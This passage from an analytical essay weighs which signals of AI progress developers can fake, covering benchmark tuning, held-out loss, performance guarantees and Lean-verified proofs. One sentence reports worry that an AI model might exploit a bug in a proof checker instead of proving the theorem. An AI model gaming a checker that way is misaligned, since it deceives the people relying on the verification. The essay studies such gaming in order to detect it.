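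Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

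Later in April 2025, a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Meta was struggling with Behemoth when it published the score, a signal that was easy to send even for a developer in that position. Outsiders quickly recognized it as misleading because they could download the model and test it themselves. If Meta had published the score without releasing a model, the doubt could have lasted much longer.

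A developer can also improve its score by training for a test it knows well. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could have lengthened its time horizon by training on cybersecurity contests. METR had described its tasks publicly, and only six in the two-to-four-hour range counted towards Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result, most of them from such contests. The model failed all six. Training it to solve three would have raised its success rate in that range from zero to 50%, with little change in its ability to do other work of that length. METR now uses newer and harder tasks, but developers face the same temptation with any test whose contents they can predict.

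### Ranking the signals

The table lists the signals roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Signal | Who bears the cost | How a stalled developer could fake it | How early it would move in a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' statements | Nobody, unless a court finds fraud | Say that progress is continuing | Possibly never |
| Job advertisements | Almost nobody | Leave them up after hiring stops | Within weeks, if at all |
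| Benchmark scores the developer chooses | The developer, slightly | Tune a special version, or leave out weak results | At the next launch |
| Cancellable computing deals | The developer, for the notice period | Sign now and cancel later | Within months, if the developer cancels |
| Insiders' share purchases | The executives who buy | Buy a small amount for show | Within days of a decision, but few executives buy |
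| Binding computing deals | The developer, and its lenders if it fails | Sign, then use the chips to serve customers | When the next contract is due, perhaps after a year |
| Performance guarantees to customers | The developer, if the model misses its target | Choose an easy target or limit the refund | When customers next sign or renew |
| A released model | The developer, which must train and run it | Very difficult once outsiders can test it | At release, though a trend needs several models |
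| Loss on a test set that a third party holds | The developer, through what rivals learn | Train on similar text, or submit a model too expensive to sell | After pretraining, often months before release |
| Checkable solutions to open problems | The developer, in computing and staff time | Overstate how much the AI contributed | Irregularly, and perhaps long after progress slows |

Share purchases by executives are weak evidence against a plateau because executives usually own many shares already. Suppose an executive with $100 million of shares buys another $1 million. If a plateau later halves the price, the new shares lose $500,000. But if the purchase reassures investors and lifts the price by 2% before then, the original holding gains $2 million. The executive would still have to sell to keep that gain, which would attract attention. Insider-trading law also weakens the signal, because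 executives who know of an unannounced breakthrough may not be allowed to buy.

A guarantee is more promising. Suppose a customer pays $100 million a year, and the developer agrees to refund $20 million if its next model does not reach a stated ECI score by the end of June. A progressing developer with a 10% chance of missing the target would expect to pay $2 million. A stalled developer with a 90% chance would expect to pay $18 million. If winning the customer's trust is worth more than $2 million and less than $18 million, only the progressing developer would gain by offering the guarantee. Quek notes that Spence described signals of this kind in 1976 and called them contingent contracts, because the payment depends on the product's quality, which the buyer can observe later. AI and cloud companies commonly guarantee that a service will be available, but customers can't tell from this whether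 the next model will be better.

A third party could measure loss on text it had never published. It would run each new base model on the text, add up the model's prediction errors and divide by the number of characters. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion from different tokenizers. The two models in the earlier example, which had the same total error of 270 but different numbers of tokens, would both score 0.27 on a file of 1,000 characters. Mowshowitz argues that figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within one company's family of models matters most. An outsider would need only that trend to spot a slowdown in pretraining.

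OpenAI's published loss does not meet this standard because, as Cotra and Denain note, the test text came from the company's own code. Even an independent test would miss gains from RL. The third party would also need the right to publish all its results, which METR did not have at Anthropic.

The signals that are hardest to fake mostly arrive late. Loss is the main exception, which makes it valuable despite its narrowness.

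### Solved problems as evidence

A solution to a famous open problem can be very hard to find but easy to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude".

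Volunteers checked the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the theorem, and several proof checkers accepted the reasoning. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of those checkers finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

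A developer that wanted to fake such a proof would need to exploit a mistake in the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a burst of bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write many different checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner built one with a formal proof of correctness. A fake proof would have to pass every checker that people ran.

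Checking a proof does not show how much of it came from the AI, so a stalled developer could hire excellent mathematicians and credit their work to its model. That is hard to believe in this case because the proof is 17 million lines long. Mathlib contained about two million lines in 2025, after hundreds of contributors had worked on it for about eight years. An AI must have written most of the proof, though people may have supplied the main ideas.

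The greater difficulty is that a solved problem shows a model's capability, not how quickly models are improving. A model that had stopped improving could keep solving open problems for months, starting with those nobody had yet given it. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Anthropic's models had become much better at mathematics by November 2026, but the company could produce a second great proof with the same model, without any further improvement.

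Outsiders cannot judge the ability of AI models from the number of problems solved without also knowing how many the models attempted. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, which its models had produced in an average of three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A model that solved 2% of the problems it tried would need 36,100 attempts to produce 722 solutions, while one that solved 20% would need 3,610.

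Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that fewer than half of these papers came with any Lean code, which a computer can check, and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. The same post, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), adds that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. In one paper, about a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might think a computer had checked the main result.

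Outsiders could get a better measure from a fixed list of unsolved problems that mathematicians chose before each model was ready. The developer would try every problem with the same amount of computing and report all the results, including failures. If each new model solved no more of the remaining problems than the last, the models' progress in mathematics would probably have slowed, although the remaining problems would also be harder.

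### When the proofs stop arriving

Developers will spend resources to prove that their models are improving, but they gain nothing by proving a plateau. OpenAI, for example, published its loss record only after the flat years had ended, and Raschka welcomed it as "great and rare transparency".

The main sign of a plateau would probably be a lack of hard-to-fake evidence of progress. Developers would still make confident statements and advertise jobs, but there would be no strong new model, independently measured loss or ambitious guarantee.

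A missing proof is more revealing when the developer has a reason to prove itself. In the earlier example, a progressing developer pays 20 to prove its progress because being believed is worth 60. If investors already assume progress, proof might be worth only 15, and even a progressing developer would not pay for it. This is roughly the situation in December 2026, when few people doubt that models are improving. A missing proof becomes more suspicious after a credible report of trouble, because the developer then has much more to gain by answering.

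In 2024, OpenAI answered doubts about its progress with an externally verified test result. Six weeks after The Information reported Orion's disappointing results, OpenAI announced o3 with scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, kept the puzzles private and confirmed that o3 had solved 75.7% of them within the foundation's cost limit. The o3 released four months later was a different version and solved only about 53% at its medium setting, so outsiders should ask whether the tested model is the one they will get. Meta gave no comparable answer after the reports about Behemoth in May 2025.

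Suppose that, within three months of a credible report of trouble, a developer that is still progressing has an 80% chance of producing hard-to-fake evidence of progress, and a stalled one has a 20% chance, perhaps by finding a new use for an old model. If the probability of a plateau starts at 10%, such evidence would lower it to about 3%. Three months without any would raise it to about 31%, and six months would raise it to about 64% if the two periods were independent.

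A developer's silence would be much weaker evidence of a plateau during a safety pause, because a developer that is still progressing might also publish no proof of it. If the chance of six months without proof were 60% for a progressing developer and 80% for a stalled one, those six months would raise the probability of a plateau from 10% to only about 13%. A refusal to let outside evaluators test the withheld model would then be stronger evidence than the lack of a release.
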